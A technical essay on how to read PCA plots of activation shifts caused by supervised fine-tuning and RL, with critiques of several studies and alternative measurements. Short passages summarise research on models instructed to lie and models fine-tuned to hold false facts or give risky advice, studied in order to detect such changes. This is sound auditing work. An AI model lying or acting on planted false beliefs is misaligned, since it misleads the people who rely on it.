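### Three stages fit in a plane, but four may not

Any three points lie in a plane, so a flat plot can show the base, SFT and RL centroids of one layer with all their distances intact, as long as its plane passes through all three. If the SFT centroid is 10 units from the base centroid, and the RL centroid is 9 units from the base and 4 from the SFT centroid, the base, SFT and RL centroids can be plotted at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (8.25, 3.6).

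For any three models, PCA on their centroids finds this plane and gives 100% explained variance. That percentage is therefore no evidence that the plot summarizes the activations well. It covers only the variance among the centroids, and activations on individual prompts may vary mostly in other directions.

A fourth centroid, for instance from a second round of RL, usually lies outside the plane of the first three. In the worst case, all four centroids are the same distance apart, say 10 units, like the corners of a triangular pyramid. Every plane then keeps only two-thirds of the variance among them, so PCA could draw them as a square with sides of 7.1 units or as a triangle with the fourth point in the middle. A reader who saw the triangle would probably take the middle model for a compromise between the others, although it is as far from each of them as they are from one another.

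A sharp turn from the SFT arrow to the RL arrow doesn't necessarily mean that RL corrected the course of SFT. If the two stages are unrelated, their shifts should be roughly at right angles, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually within 2 degrees of perpendicular. Real shifts probably vary in fewer directions than that, so unrelated shifts can be further from perpendicular.

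### One point per layer

In the layer panels of Xu et al. and Huan et al., each layer has its own principal components, so a shift to the right at layer 3 is in a different direction from a shift to the right at layer 30. Distances are therefore meaningful only between the base and tuned points of the same layer. Readers also can't tell which layers moved unless the points are labeled.

Activations often spread over a wider range in later layers, as in Zhou and Srikumar's plots of BERT. If training moved every layer by the same fraction of its spread, the last layers would still appear to have moved furthest. Dividing each layer's shift by the typical distance between the base model's vectors at that layer corrects for this.

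A panel with many displaced points can also exaggerate how widespread a change is. The residual stream carries each layer's contribution forward, so a single change that enters at layer 5 of a 32-layer model displaces the points for all 28 layers from 5 to 32, unless a later layer cancels it. To find where a change enters, a researcher can subtract the previous layer's shift vector from each layer's in the full activation space. The result is the change in what that layer adds to the stream.

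A simple line chart avoids several of these problems. It plots the length of the shift in the full space against the layer number, so it keeps the layers in order and needs no PCA, but it does not show the shift's direction.

### How the PCA shift works

The quantity behind the layer panels is the PCA shift, which Xu and colleagues define as follows. For each layer, they fit PCA to the base model's activations. They then project both models' activations onto the base model's PC1 and PC2 and average over the inputs. Let a and b be the base model's averages on the two components, and a′ and b′ the tuned model's. The layer's two points are

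base: (0, b)  and  tuned: (a′ − a, b′).

If a layer's averages are 120 and 300 in the base model and 126 and 308 in the tuned model, the points are (0, 300) and (6, 308). The distance between them is √(6² + 8²), or 10.

The horizontal coordinate is a change, while the vertical coordinate is a position measured from the origin of the activation space. The vertical spread of the base points therefore shows how far each layer's centroid lies from the origin along PC2, which is unrelated to training. If the calculation subtracted the base mean first, b would be zero at every layer and all the base points would fall on one spot.

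That spread can make the shift hard to see. In Huan and colleagues' panels for two SFT models, the vertical scale goes up to 1,000, while the printed distances include 7.45 and 25.35. Plotting b′ − b instead of b′ would put every base point at the origin without changing any layer's distance.

Huan and colleagues' definition is less precise about the axes. They write that they apply PCA to the hidden states of each model state, which could mean a separate fit for each. Separate fits would cause serious errors because the averages would refer to different directions. For example, if a centroid lies 300 units from the origin, perpendicular to the base model's PC1, and the tuned model's PC1 tilts towards it by 2 degrees, the average projection goes from 0 to about 10.5 even though the centroid has not moved. Huan and colleagues probably used the base model's axes too, since the two papers share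 an author who worked on the PCA analysis.

### Two summaries that can disagree

Xu and colleagues summarise a panel by the mean PCA distance, which is the average of the distances across layers. Huan and colleagues use the distance between two "representation centers", each of which is the average of one model's points over all layers.

The distance between centres is never larger than the mean PCA distance. They are equal only when every layer moves in the same direction on the plot, because opposite movements cancel in the centres.

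The sign of each layer's PC1 is arbitrary, so this cancellation may be too. A change of sign can even reverse a comparison between two models that share the base model's axes:

| Displacements of the two layers | Mean PCA distance | Distance between centres | Distance between centres after flipping layer 2's PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: (10, 0) and (−10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Model B: (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

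Model A moved further at both layers, and the mean PCA distance shows this whatever the signs of the components. The distance between centres can rank either model first, depending on which signs the software chose. Adding more layers doesn't solve the problem. If each of 40 layers moves 10 units along its own PC1, with random signs, the distance between centres is typically about 1.6 but could be anything from 0 to 10.

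If neighbouring layers have similar principal components, a consistent rule for choosing the components' signs would help, but Huan and colleagues do not describe one. Recomputing their distances as mean PCA distances would show whether their ranking of models depends on the signs.

One layer with very large activations can dominate the mean PCA distance. If 31 layers move 1 unit and the last moves 100, the mean is 4.1, which isn't close to the distance any layer moved. Sampling error also always pushes the mean up, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. If nothing has changed and each layer's average has a standard error of 1 on both axes, the expected distance is about 1.25.

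The PCA distance also varies between training runs. Xu and colleagues repeated their unlearning experiments on the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, using four random seeds and shuffling the order of the deletion requests. At the lowest learning rate, the mean distance on the text to be forgotten was 9.62, with a standard deviation of 5.66. A difference of a few units between two models trained once each could therefore easily be due to chance.

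### Why random steps draw a smooth curve

A checkpoint path joins the centroids of checkpoints in training order. The line between two centroids doesn't show where the model was between those checkpoints, although it suggests continuous movement. The path's curved shape can also be an artefact of fitting PCA to the same checkpoints that the path joins.

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a random walk, in which each position is the previous position plus a random step. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, two positions are then about 2 step lengths apart after 4 steps, 3 after 9 steps and 10 after 100. The distance between two positions depends almost entirely on the number of steps between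 them, and PCA picks up this regularity.

The direction of greatest variation separates early positions from late ones, and the next separates the middle of the walk from both ends. For a walk of n steps, the position at step t along the k-th component is proportional to

cos(πkt/n),

and in the limit of a long walk that component explains a share

6/(π²k²)

of the variance. The shares fall quickly because random steps accumulate over long stretches, so slow waves have much larger amplitudes than fast ones. PC1 explains 60.8% of the variance and PC2 explains 15.2%, which makes 76% on two axes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round this up to about 80% in their text. A high explained variance is therefore no sign that the path really lies near a plane.

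On a plot of PC1 against PC2, the random walk forms a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The path runs down one arm, turns exactly halfway through the walk and runs up the other. The turn alone is therefore not evidence that training had two phases. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the walk matched the predicted curves almost perfectly. The steps don't need to follow a particular distribution, as long as they average to zero and can vary in many more directions than there are steps.

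A short series of checkpoints gives nearly the same picture. For 13 checkpoints joined by random steps of equal length in a very high-dimensional space, the first two principal components explain 77% of the variance. The plot shows the first and last steps at about 0.21 of their true length and the two middle steps at about 0.40. This would make training appear to start slowly, speed up and then slow down, although the model moved equally far at every step.

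Real training isn't a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, over 150,000 training steps. The variances of the components resembled those of a random walk, except that PC1 explained much more of the total, especially towards the end. They expect this pattern from a random walk with drift, a consistent movement in one direction added to the random steps. PC1 follows the drift, while the other components behave like those of a walk without it. Long movement along PC1 can therefore reflect a real trend even when the bend along PC2 does not.

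Movement can also continue after training has stopped making progress. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed a random walk with a pull towards an optimum. If the pull removes 1% of the remaining distance at each step, a walk that starts at the optimum behaves like an ordinary random walk for roughly 50 steps. After that, it wanders at a nearly constant distance of about 7 step lengths from the optimum. Two late checkpoints can be 10 step lengths apart even though neither is better.

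All these results concern paths of weights, whereas activation plots show centroids. The artefact should also appear in activation plots when the weight changes are small, because the centroids then move roughly in proportion to those changes. It may be weaker if the activations can move in only a few directions.

Fitting the axes to the base model's activations avoids the artefact, because those axes don't depend on the path. A random walk then appears as a jagged line. Researchers can also divide the distance between the first and last checkpoints by the total length of the path, measuring both in the full space. A straight path gives 1, and 12 random steps of equal length give about 0.29. A researcher who has only the PCA plot of the checkpoints can't use the smoothness of the path to tell orderly training from a random process.

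### SFT followed by RL in the Atomic Skills study

Cheng and colleagues combined layer points and centroids to follow a model through SFT and then RL. Their main model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Their questions were about invented people connected by 39 relations, such as "spouse" and "boss", and took two to five steps to answer. Combined questions need both remembered facts and facts from the prompt. One asks for the occupation of the business partner of a company's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the partner.

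The study compared two training recipes. The first used SFT on recall questions and prompt questions separately, followed by RL on combined questions. The second used combined questions for both stages. In both, RL rewarded only correct final answers.

The recipes differed most on combined questions with a relation that appeared in none of the training questions. Over three training runs, the first recipe averaged 48.8% on these (95% interval 44.8% to 52.8%) and the second averaged 31.5% (22.7% to 40.3%). On new sequences of familiar relations, the two were about equal, at 66.3% and 67.5%.

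To explain the gap, Cheng and colleagues plotted, after SFT and after RL, how each recipe had shifted the model's activations at each layer. Each panel compares a target model with an anchor model, whose activations set the axes.

Under the first recipe, recall questions and prompt questions were separate after SFT and remained so after RL, when the combined questions lay close to both groups. Under the second recipe, all three types were still clustered near the origin after RL. Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that separating the two skills during SFT gives RL a better basis for combining them.

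The effect of RL is hard to read from the plots mainly because Cheng and colleagues do not specify which model serves as the anchor in each panel. If the original model is the anchor throughout, the RL panels show the combined effect of SFT and RL. In that case, if SFT shifted the activations by 10 units and RL by 1, the SFT and RL panels would look almost the same, and the separation would be "maintained" only because RL moved the activations so little. If the SFT model is the anchor in the RL panels, they show RL's own effect, and the separation in them is new movement. Cheng and colleagues do not report the lengths of the shifts, which could help determine which interpretation is correct.

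The panels' larger markers average the shifts over layers, so opposing shifts can cancel out, as they can in Huan and colleagues' representation centres. Cancellation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the recipes, because the second recipe's axes also cover a smaller range, which suggests that its individual layers moved less. The smaller range makes those shifts look larger than they would on the first recipe's axes.

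Two recipes are also too few to link separation to generalisation, especially as they differ in the type and amount of SFT data. Cheng and colleagues trained a third model with SFT on a mixture of all three question types, and it reached 43.3% on questions with unseen relations without any RL. If generalisation depends on separation, this model should show separation too, but the PCA comparison covers only the two main recipes.

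Their analysis of mistakes is better evidence that RL affected the two models differently. They took questions that a model got wrong both before and after RL and located the first wrong step in each answer. For the first recipe, the share of first errors that involved a fact from the prompt fell from 86% to 30%, and the average first error moved from 18.5% of the way through the reasoning to 71.8%. For the second recipe, the share fell only from 90% to 86%. RL therefore changed where the first model fails, but these figures do not show that this change is related to the separation in the plot. Testing that would require an intervention, such as pushing the two groups of activations together and measuring whether accuracy on combined questions falls.

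## Checking a plotted shift against other measurements

A shift on a plot may come from the choice of axes, from side effects that any training would have, or from a change that affects what the model does. To find out which, a researcher can measure the shift in the full activation space and compare it with the shift from a control run. They can also compute centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score, between the two models' activations, and test whether a probe trained on the base model still works on the tuned one. Finally, they can add or remove the shift to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

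### Distance and angle in the full space

The first measurement is the length of the shift vector relative to the typical distance between the base model's vectors. Paired cosine similarity is the average cosine between each prompt's base vector and its tuned vector. It can also reveal shifts in individual prompts' vectors that cancel out in the centroid.

A high cosine can make two vectors seem more similar than they are. If both have the same length and their cosine is c, the length of the difference between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length. This is about 9% at a cosine of 0.996 and 28% at 0.96.

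A component that all prompts share raises the cosine further. Suppose each base vector is the sum of a shared component of length 5 and a prompt-specific component of length 1, all perpendicular to one another. If training replaces each prompt-specific component with a new perpendicular one of the same length, the paired cosine is still 25/26, or 0.96, even though everything that distinguished the prompts has changed. The cosine between two different prompts in the base model is also 0.96, so it should be reported alongside the paired cosine for comparison. Subtracting the base mean from both models' vectors before computing the cosine removes the shared component.

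*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) measures drift in the full space but shows only the PCA plots, so readers can't check whether the full-space distances rank the training methods in the same order as the arrow lengths. The paper proposes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with a penalty on changes to the strongest directions of each weight matrix. It compares this method with ordinary SFT, importance-weighted SFT and dynamic fine-tuning on one Llama and two Qwen models, trained on about 25,000 mathematics examples. Dynamic fine-tuning often had the longest arrows in the plots.

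The ranking by drift doesn't match the ranking by forgetting in any simple way. The study tested each model on six benchmarks outside mathematics, with four attempts per question. The table shows the change from the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, mean accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, any of four correct | Qwen2.5-3B, mean accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B, any of four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
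| Ordinary SFT | −1.42 | +0.43 | −6.20 | +0.57 |
| Importance-weighted SFT | −1.97 | −1.27 | −5.73 | −1.51 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | −0.42 | −2.50 | −3.49 | −3.45 |
| Rotation-preserving SFT | −0.67 | +0.94 | −4.56 | +1.38 |

Dynamic fine-tuning lost the least mean accuracy but the most on the "any of four" score. The paper attributes the small loss in accuracy to the method also learning less mathematics. On both Qwen models, its mean accuracy in mathematics ended below the base model's. If that explanation is right, the model that learned least moved furthest, which is a good reason not to treat distance as a measure of how much a model learned.

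### Control runs

Some of the shift would probably appear after any training of similar length. A second run with a different random seed shows how much of the shift is reproducible. If both runs move the centroid 10 units and end 2 units apart, the cosine between their shift vectors is 0.98, so they moved in nearly the same direction. If they end 14 units apart, the cosine is 0.02, and the direction of the arrow on the plot is specific to that run. Two seeds give only a rough idea of the variation. In the unlearning experiments of Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation over four seeds was more than half the mean distance.

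The other useful control is to train the base model on unrelated text with the same number of updates, learning rate, batch size and sequence length. Suppose training on mathematics produces a shift of 10 units, training on cookery texts produces a shift of 8 units, and the cosine between the two shifts is 0.9. The difference between them is then √(100 + 64 − 144), or about 4.5 units, so less than half of the original shift is specific to mathematics. For RL, a control could reward answers at random, so that the model still trains on its own outputs but the rewards carry no information about which are right.

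Control runs are expensive, and a badly matched one can mislead. *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that an invented object is both a square and a circle. Afterwards, the share of answers that reconciled the two shapes, for instance by proposing a cylinder, fell from 9.0% to 1.0%, and the share that picked one shape rose from 3.6% to 30.8%. The paper attributes this to a "topological schism" in the model's latent space. Its comparison model learned definitions and tautologies instead, but the two training runs also differed in other ways:

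| Setting | Contradiction model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Training sentences | 110 | 950 |
| Length of training | 50 steps | 3 passes through the data |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

The contradiction model was also trained with its base weights compressed to four bits. Any of these differences could separate the two models' activations. A better control would use the same settings and 110 sentences that give the object two compatible properties, such as "square" and "red". The contradiction model's answers did change, but the evidence for a schism is weak. The figure showing a barrier between squares and circles is a schematic drawing, and the plots of real vectors show only that the models differ.

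### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether training has preserved the pattern of similarities among inputs. Let X contain the base model's vectors and Y the tuned model's, with one row per prompt in the same order, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives it, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. According to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), it ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means perfect alignment.

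CKA stays the same if training shifts all the vectors by the same amount, rotates them together, or multiplies them all by one number. The shift has no effect because CKA subtracts the means. In the three-number example used to explain PCA, every vector moved by 3 units and CKA is exactly 1. A high CKA therefore can't rule out a plotted centroid shift, but it does suggest that the shift didn't change how the inputs are arranged relative to each other.

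CKA depends mostly on directions of high variance. The base vectors in that example were (4, 0, 0), (−4, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). CKA is still 0.998 if training sets the second coordinate to zero, even though the model no longer distinguishes the last two prompts. It falls to 0.75 if training multiplies that coordinate by 4, although the model loses no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also lists unequal scaling of features as one cause of lower linear CKA, and notes that a score from a finite set of inputs generally guarantees similarity only on those inputs.

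Too few prompts can inflate CKA. For two sets of pure noise with p independent coordinates and n prompts, the expected CKA is roughly p/(p + n). With 4,096 coordinates, that is about 0.98 for 100 prompts and still 0.29 for 10,000. The inflation is smaller in real activations because their coordinates are correlated, but the unbiased version of CKA that *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* mentions is still worth using.

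A reference value also helps in interpreting a CKA score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a 2019 test in which CKA detected similarity between matching layers of networks trained from different random seeds, while several other measures did not. A tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so a score that would be high for two unrelated networks may be low for this pair. The CKA between the base model and a control run is a fairer reference than a score from unrelated networks.

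One score for all the prompts can also hide a large change in a few of them. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) uses a similarity measure that scores each input separately. In the example where CKA was 0.998, comparing the tables row by row would show that two prompts had kept all their dot products and the other two had lost theirs.

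### Carrying a probe from one model to the other

Distances and CKA don't show whether a particular piece of information is still where it was. To test that, a researcher can repeat the comparison from the 2020 study of semantic classes in BERT, using a linear probe that separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. The researcher applies the base model's probe and a new probe, trained on the tuned model's vectors, to the tuned model's vectors for unseen prompts. If both probes work, the information has stayed in place. If only the new one works, the information has moved. If neither works, a linear probe can no longer detect it.

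A probe fitted before training can fail afterward simply because training shifted all its scores by the same amount. Suppose its scores average −2 for harmless requests and +2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold at 0. It is right 98% of the time. If training adds 3 to every score, most harmless requests end up above the threshold and accuracy falls to 58%, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Subtracting each model's mean activation vector before applying the probe fixes this, provided both means are computed on the same prompts.

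Comparing directions gives more detail than comparing probe accuracy. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, did this within single models instructed either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the direction at each layer from the centroid of false statements to the centroid of true ones. They plotted the results with PCA but computed every measurement in the full space. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers where true and false statements first separate, then became perpendicular and finally almost opposite in later layers. A probe trained on honest prompts at a late layer would therefore tend to give reversed answers on lying prompts, and training a separate probe for each condition could miss the reversal. The same comparison can be made between a base model and a tuned one.

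### Adding or removing the shift

None of the checks so far shows that the shift affects behaviour. An intervention can. Adding the shift vector d to the base model's activations while it generates text tests whether the shift is enough to produce the tuned model's behaviour. To test whether the tuned model needs the shift, a researcher can replace its activations along d with the base model's and leave everything else alone:

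h_new = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_tuned, with P = ddᵀ/|d|².

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along d, and I − P keeps the rest. Either test needs a comparison direction, because changing activations along any direction may affect the output.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models trained to have a known peculiarity, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 samples of text unrelated to that training through each model and its predecessor, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then used a technique called Patchscope to insert each averaged difference into a prompt and record which tokens the model predicted. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20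 tokens were relevant to the training topic.

Minder and colleagues also steered the tuned model with the shift, adding a scaled-up version of it at every token and using the largest scale that kept the text coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. When prompted for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced one with a "cozy cat coffee". For most of the other models, the steered text closely resembled the training data. This shows that the shift carries the content of the training, but because they steered the tuned model, it doesn't show whether the shift could turn the base model into the tuned one.

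An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained to do, using the Patchscope and steering results. This tested whether the vectors were informative to someone who didn't already know the answer. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent without those results identified it for 39%, with fifty chances. Other language models graded the answers, which adds some noise, but not enough to explain the gap.

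The removal test applied the formula above to three models trained on false facts. Removing the shift made all three worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, which supports Minder and colleagues' view that the shift is a form of overfitting. They argue that the training documents all share a topic, so a constant push towards that topic lowers the loss. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, about as much as it did when the test used comparison directions instead. Each comparison direction was the difference between two of the base model's own activations. Minder and colleagues rejected random directions because the model may barely respond to them, which would make almost any real direction look important.

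After training on one narrow topic, a long centroid arrow may mainly show a constant push towards that topic. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data, even one part in ten, substantially reduced the traces, although some models then absorbed the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. The agent identified the narrow objective about as well from a comparison spanning both chat training and a narrow final stage as from one covering that stage alone. Much of the direction of an arrow from the original base model to the final one can therefore come from a short last stage.

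Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in honest runs with their averages from lying runs. Doing this for a few heads in the middle layers changed both the answers and the rotation, while doing it for the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. They conclude only that the rotation and the lying have some common cause, and do not claim that one produces the other.

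### Similar vectors, different features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can give a very different result from raw vectors. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with 2,000 examples for most of them. He passed the activations from before and after fine-tuning through unmodified SAEs that Google had trained on the original model. The table gives the average cosine similarity at the end of fine-tuning for layer 22 of 26.

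| Task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (logical inference) | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.873 |

At layer 7, the lowest value was 0.996 for raw activations and 0.874 for SAE features. Chopra concludes that there was a substantial change in meaning that the stable activations do not show. He argues that any change in the SAE's output must come from the model because the SAE was frozen.

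That argument establishes that the activations changed, because a fixed function gives different outputs only for different inputs, but it doesn't establish that the change is large. The raw figure of 0.960 does understate the change. It already corresponds to a difference about 28% as long as the activation vectors themselves, and a component shared by all tokens could be masking a larger one. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before computing its features, which may remove some of that shared component. The two columns would therefore differ to some extent even if they described the same modest change.

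The SAE can also magnify small changes. These SAEs set a feature's value to zero if it is below that feature's threshold. If the threshold is 1 and training lowers the value from 1.05 to 0.95, the feature's output drops from 1.05 to 0. If many features are near their thresholds, small changes like this could produce a low cosine between the feature outputs before and after training.

Another limitation is that the SAE was trained on the original model. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the SAE has no feature for it and may spread it over several unrelated ones. Chopra found that fine-tuning disturbed many features with no apparent link to the task, such as features for code after training on logical inference. He takes this as a sign that fine-tuning is imprecise, but an SAE that no longer fits the model could produce the same result.

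Two tests that take little compute would help explain the low similarity between SAE features. The first compares how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations from before and after training. The second adds random noise to the original activations, scaled to the same length as the change from training, and measures the feature similarity again. If the noise also lowers the similarity to about 0.56, the low figure reflects the SAE's sensitivity. If the similarity stays at 0.9, training has moved the activations in directions that affect the features unusually strongly. Chopra reports neither test, so although his results are good evidence that raw cosine similarity misses something, they are weak evidence of how much it misses.

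He also reports that safety training disturbed 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and that no other task disturbed more features at the earlier layer than at the later one. This finding depends on his counting method, which first selects the directions of change that switch an unusual number of features on or off, then lists the ten most affected features for each direction. The counts are therefore always ten times the number of selected directions, so the difference reflects only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

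### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder avoids the problem of a dictionary that has seen only one model. It is a variant of the SAE that learns from the paired activations of two or more models. For each input it computes one set of feature values f₁, f₂, …, and uses them to reconstruct both models' vectors:

h_base ≈ b + Σ fᵢvᵢ  and  h_tuned ≈ b′ + Σ fᵢvᵢ′.

Each feature has one direction in the base model, vᵢ, and another in the tuned model, vᵢ′. If the two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature. If only vᵢ is close to zero, the feature may be new, while a vᵢ′ alone close to zero suggests that training removed the feature. Minder and colleagues mention a related approach that starts with an SAE for the base model, continues training it on the tuned model, and tracks how its features change.

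Crosscoders can overstate the number of new features. Training usually penalises the total strength of the features, to keep few of them active at once, and this can shrink a weak direction to exactly zero. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and a direction of length 0.1 in the base model. Removing that direction adds 0.01 to the squared error, but if the penalty is 0.2 per unit of length, the penalty falls by 0.02. The crosscoder therefore drops the direction, and a feature that is weak in the base model appears to be unique to the tuned model. Measuring how strongly the base model's activations vary along vᵢ′, the feature's direction in the tuned model, would reveal such cases.

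A crosscoder's features can also miss a uniform shift, the change that a centroid plot shows best, because the constants b and b′ can absorb it.

### When the measurements disagree

When the measurements disagree, it is usually because they are sensitive to different kinds of change. The pattern of disagreement often suggests an explanation and a way to test it.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | How to test it |
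|---|---|---|
| The plot shows a shift, but a control run moves just as far in the same direction | A side effect of further training | Subtract the control's shift |
| The plot shows no shift, but the full-space distance is large | The shift lies outside the plotted plane | Compute the captured share |
| The centroid moves far, but CKA is close to 1 | A uniform shift or a rotation | Subtract each model's mean and measure the paired distances again |
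| Raw cosine is high, but SAE features differ | A change in low-variance directions, or a poorly fitting SAE | Add matched noise and compare reconstruction errors |
| The old probe fails, but a new one works | The information has moved, or the threshold no longer fits | Subtract the means and compare the probes' directions |
| The shift is large, but removing it doesn't affect behaviour | A by-product of training, or the wrong layer or position | Repeat the intervention at other layers and positions |

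If the plot and the other measurements still disagree, the measurement that tests the claim most directly should count most. Distance in the full activation space, compared with a control, is the best evidence of how far activations moved, while probes are better for testing what information they contain. A claim that the shift explains a behaviour needs an intervention, even if the plot is clear. A small shift can also accompany a large change in behaviour, because the change may affect only a few prompts or appear only once the model starts to write its answer.

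### What a published plot should report

- The text, who or what wrote it, the token position, the layer and the number of prompts.
- The axes, the explained variance and the full-space length of the shift, as in the sample caption for the three-number example.
- The share of the shift that the plot captures, and an interval from resampling the prompts.
- The same full-space length for a second seed or a matched control run.
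- The result of at least one test that fits the claim, such as a carried-over probe for a claim about information or an intervention for a claim about behaviour.

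## Do the plots show that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning?

Huan and colleagues concluded from their plots that RL largely preserves a model's representations and that SFT disrupts them. Their data partly support this, since the RL model's activations moved less than the SFT models' did in both direct comparisons from a shared base model. But the SFT runs in their main experiment used a learning rate fifty times higher, and the size of a shift does not reliably indicate how much ability a model lost.

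### The experiment with 47,000 maths problems

For the main comparison, Huan and colleagues used 47,000 problems to train three models from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with RL and two with SFT. One SFT model learned from solutions that Qwen3-32B generated after reasoning at length ("thinking"), and the other from solutions it generated more directly.

They tested the models on four benchmarks of competition-style mathematics, four of other reasoning (programming, graduate science, planning and medical exams) and four they class as non-reasoning. The last four cover questions about a passage, common sense about time, following instructions, and telling facts from fabrications. The table shows the average PCA shift and the average accuracy, in per cent, for each group.

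| Model | Shift, maths | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, other reasoning | Accuracy, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| SFT with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |

The accuracies here are averages of the individual benchmark scores. A few differ from the averages printed in the paper. For example, the paper lists 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.

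The RL model has the smallest shift in every group, and it is the only one of the three that improved on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues attribute this improvement to the small shift, arguing that RL keeps the model's features stable, so learning mathematics doesn't damage its other abilities.

They also found that RL changed the model's output probabilities less than SFT did. KL divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to each possible next token, and it is 0 if they agree exactly. On MATH500 it was 0.084 for the RL model and 0.372 for SFT without thinking. On IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, the values were 0.019 and 0.283. RL recipes often include a penalty that limits this divergence, but Huan and colleagues switched it off, so it can't explain the RL model's low values.

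This is good evidence that the RL model stayed closer to the base model, and it doesn't depend on the axes of the plots. Some of the gap comes directly from the training data, though, because SFT taught the model to write like Qwen3-32B, while RL reinforced answers that the model had written itself.

### Does a smaller shift mean a smaller loss?

On non-reasoning tasks, the RL model and the model trained by SFT with thinking shifted by almost the same amount, 36.9 and 38.2. With one training run per method, that difference could easily be chance. Their accuracy changed in opposite directions, though, with the RL model gaining 7.6 percentage points and the SFT model losing 24.5. The model trained by SFT without thinking shifted three times as far as the one trained with thinking, but its accuracy fell less, by 16.6 points.

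Huan and colleagues report the accuracy results as a transferability index. For each benchmark they calculate the relative change from the base model's score, then average these changes within each group. The index for non-reasoning tasks is

100 × (average relative change on non-reasoning tasks) / (average relative change on maths).

The score is +29.3 for RL, −41.2 for SFT with thinking and −250.2 for SFT without thinking. The last score is so low mainly because the loss on non-reasoning tasks is divided by a small gain on maths. In relative terms, the model without thinking lost 45% on non-reasoning tasks, compared with 65% for the model with thinking, but it gained only 18% on maths, compared with 157%. The positive score for RL depends heavily on CoQA, a benchmark of questions about a passage. The RL model's result on CoQA rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, which accounts for 88% of its relative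 gain.

Their tables include three more models tuned from Qwen3-14B-Base. Two come from a second comparison of RL and SFT, which used the General-Reasoner dataset. The third is Qwen3-14B, the developer's own general-purpose version. Comparing models with the same base avoids differences in scale between base models.

| Model tuned from Qwen3-14B-Base | Shift, non-reasoning | Change in non-reasoning accuracy, points |
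|---|---|---|
| RL on maths | 36.9 | +7.6 |
| SFT on maths, with thinking | 38.2 | −24.5 |
| General-Reasoner, RL | 64.8 | +0.3 |
| SFT on maths, without thinking | 113.7 | −16.6 |
| General-Reasoner, SFT | 118.2 | −22.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, answering without thinking | 129.8 | +24.4 |

In the General-Reasoner pair, RL again moved the activations less than SFT did. But the General-Reasoner RL model moved much further than the maths model trained by SFT with thinking, and it kept its accuracy. The model with the largest shift improved the most. A large shift can therefore accompany useful learning as well as damage, and the plot doesn't show which has happened.

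Qwen3-14B's results also suggest that some of the losses have little to do with stored knowledge. With the same weights, the model averages 70.1% on the non-reasoning tasks when it answers directly and 29.3% when the prompt turns thinking on. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell facts from fabrications, accuracy falls from 70.7% to 5.5%. A model that had forgotten the facts would still guess correctly about half the time on a two-way choice, so a score this low suggests that the scoring software could not find an answer in the expected form.

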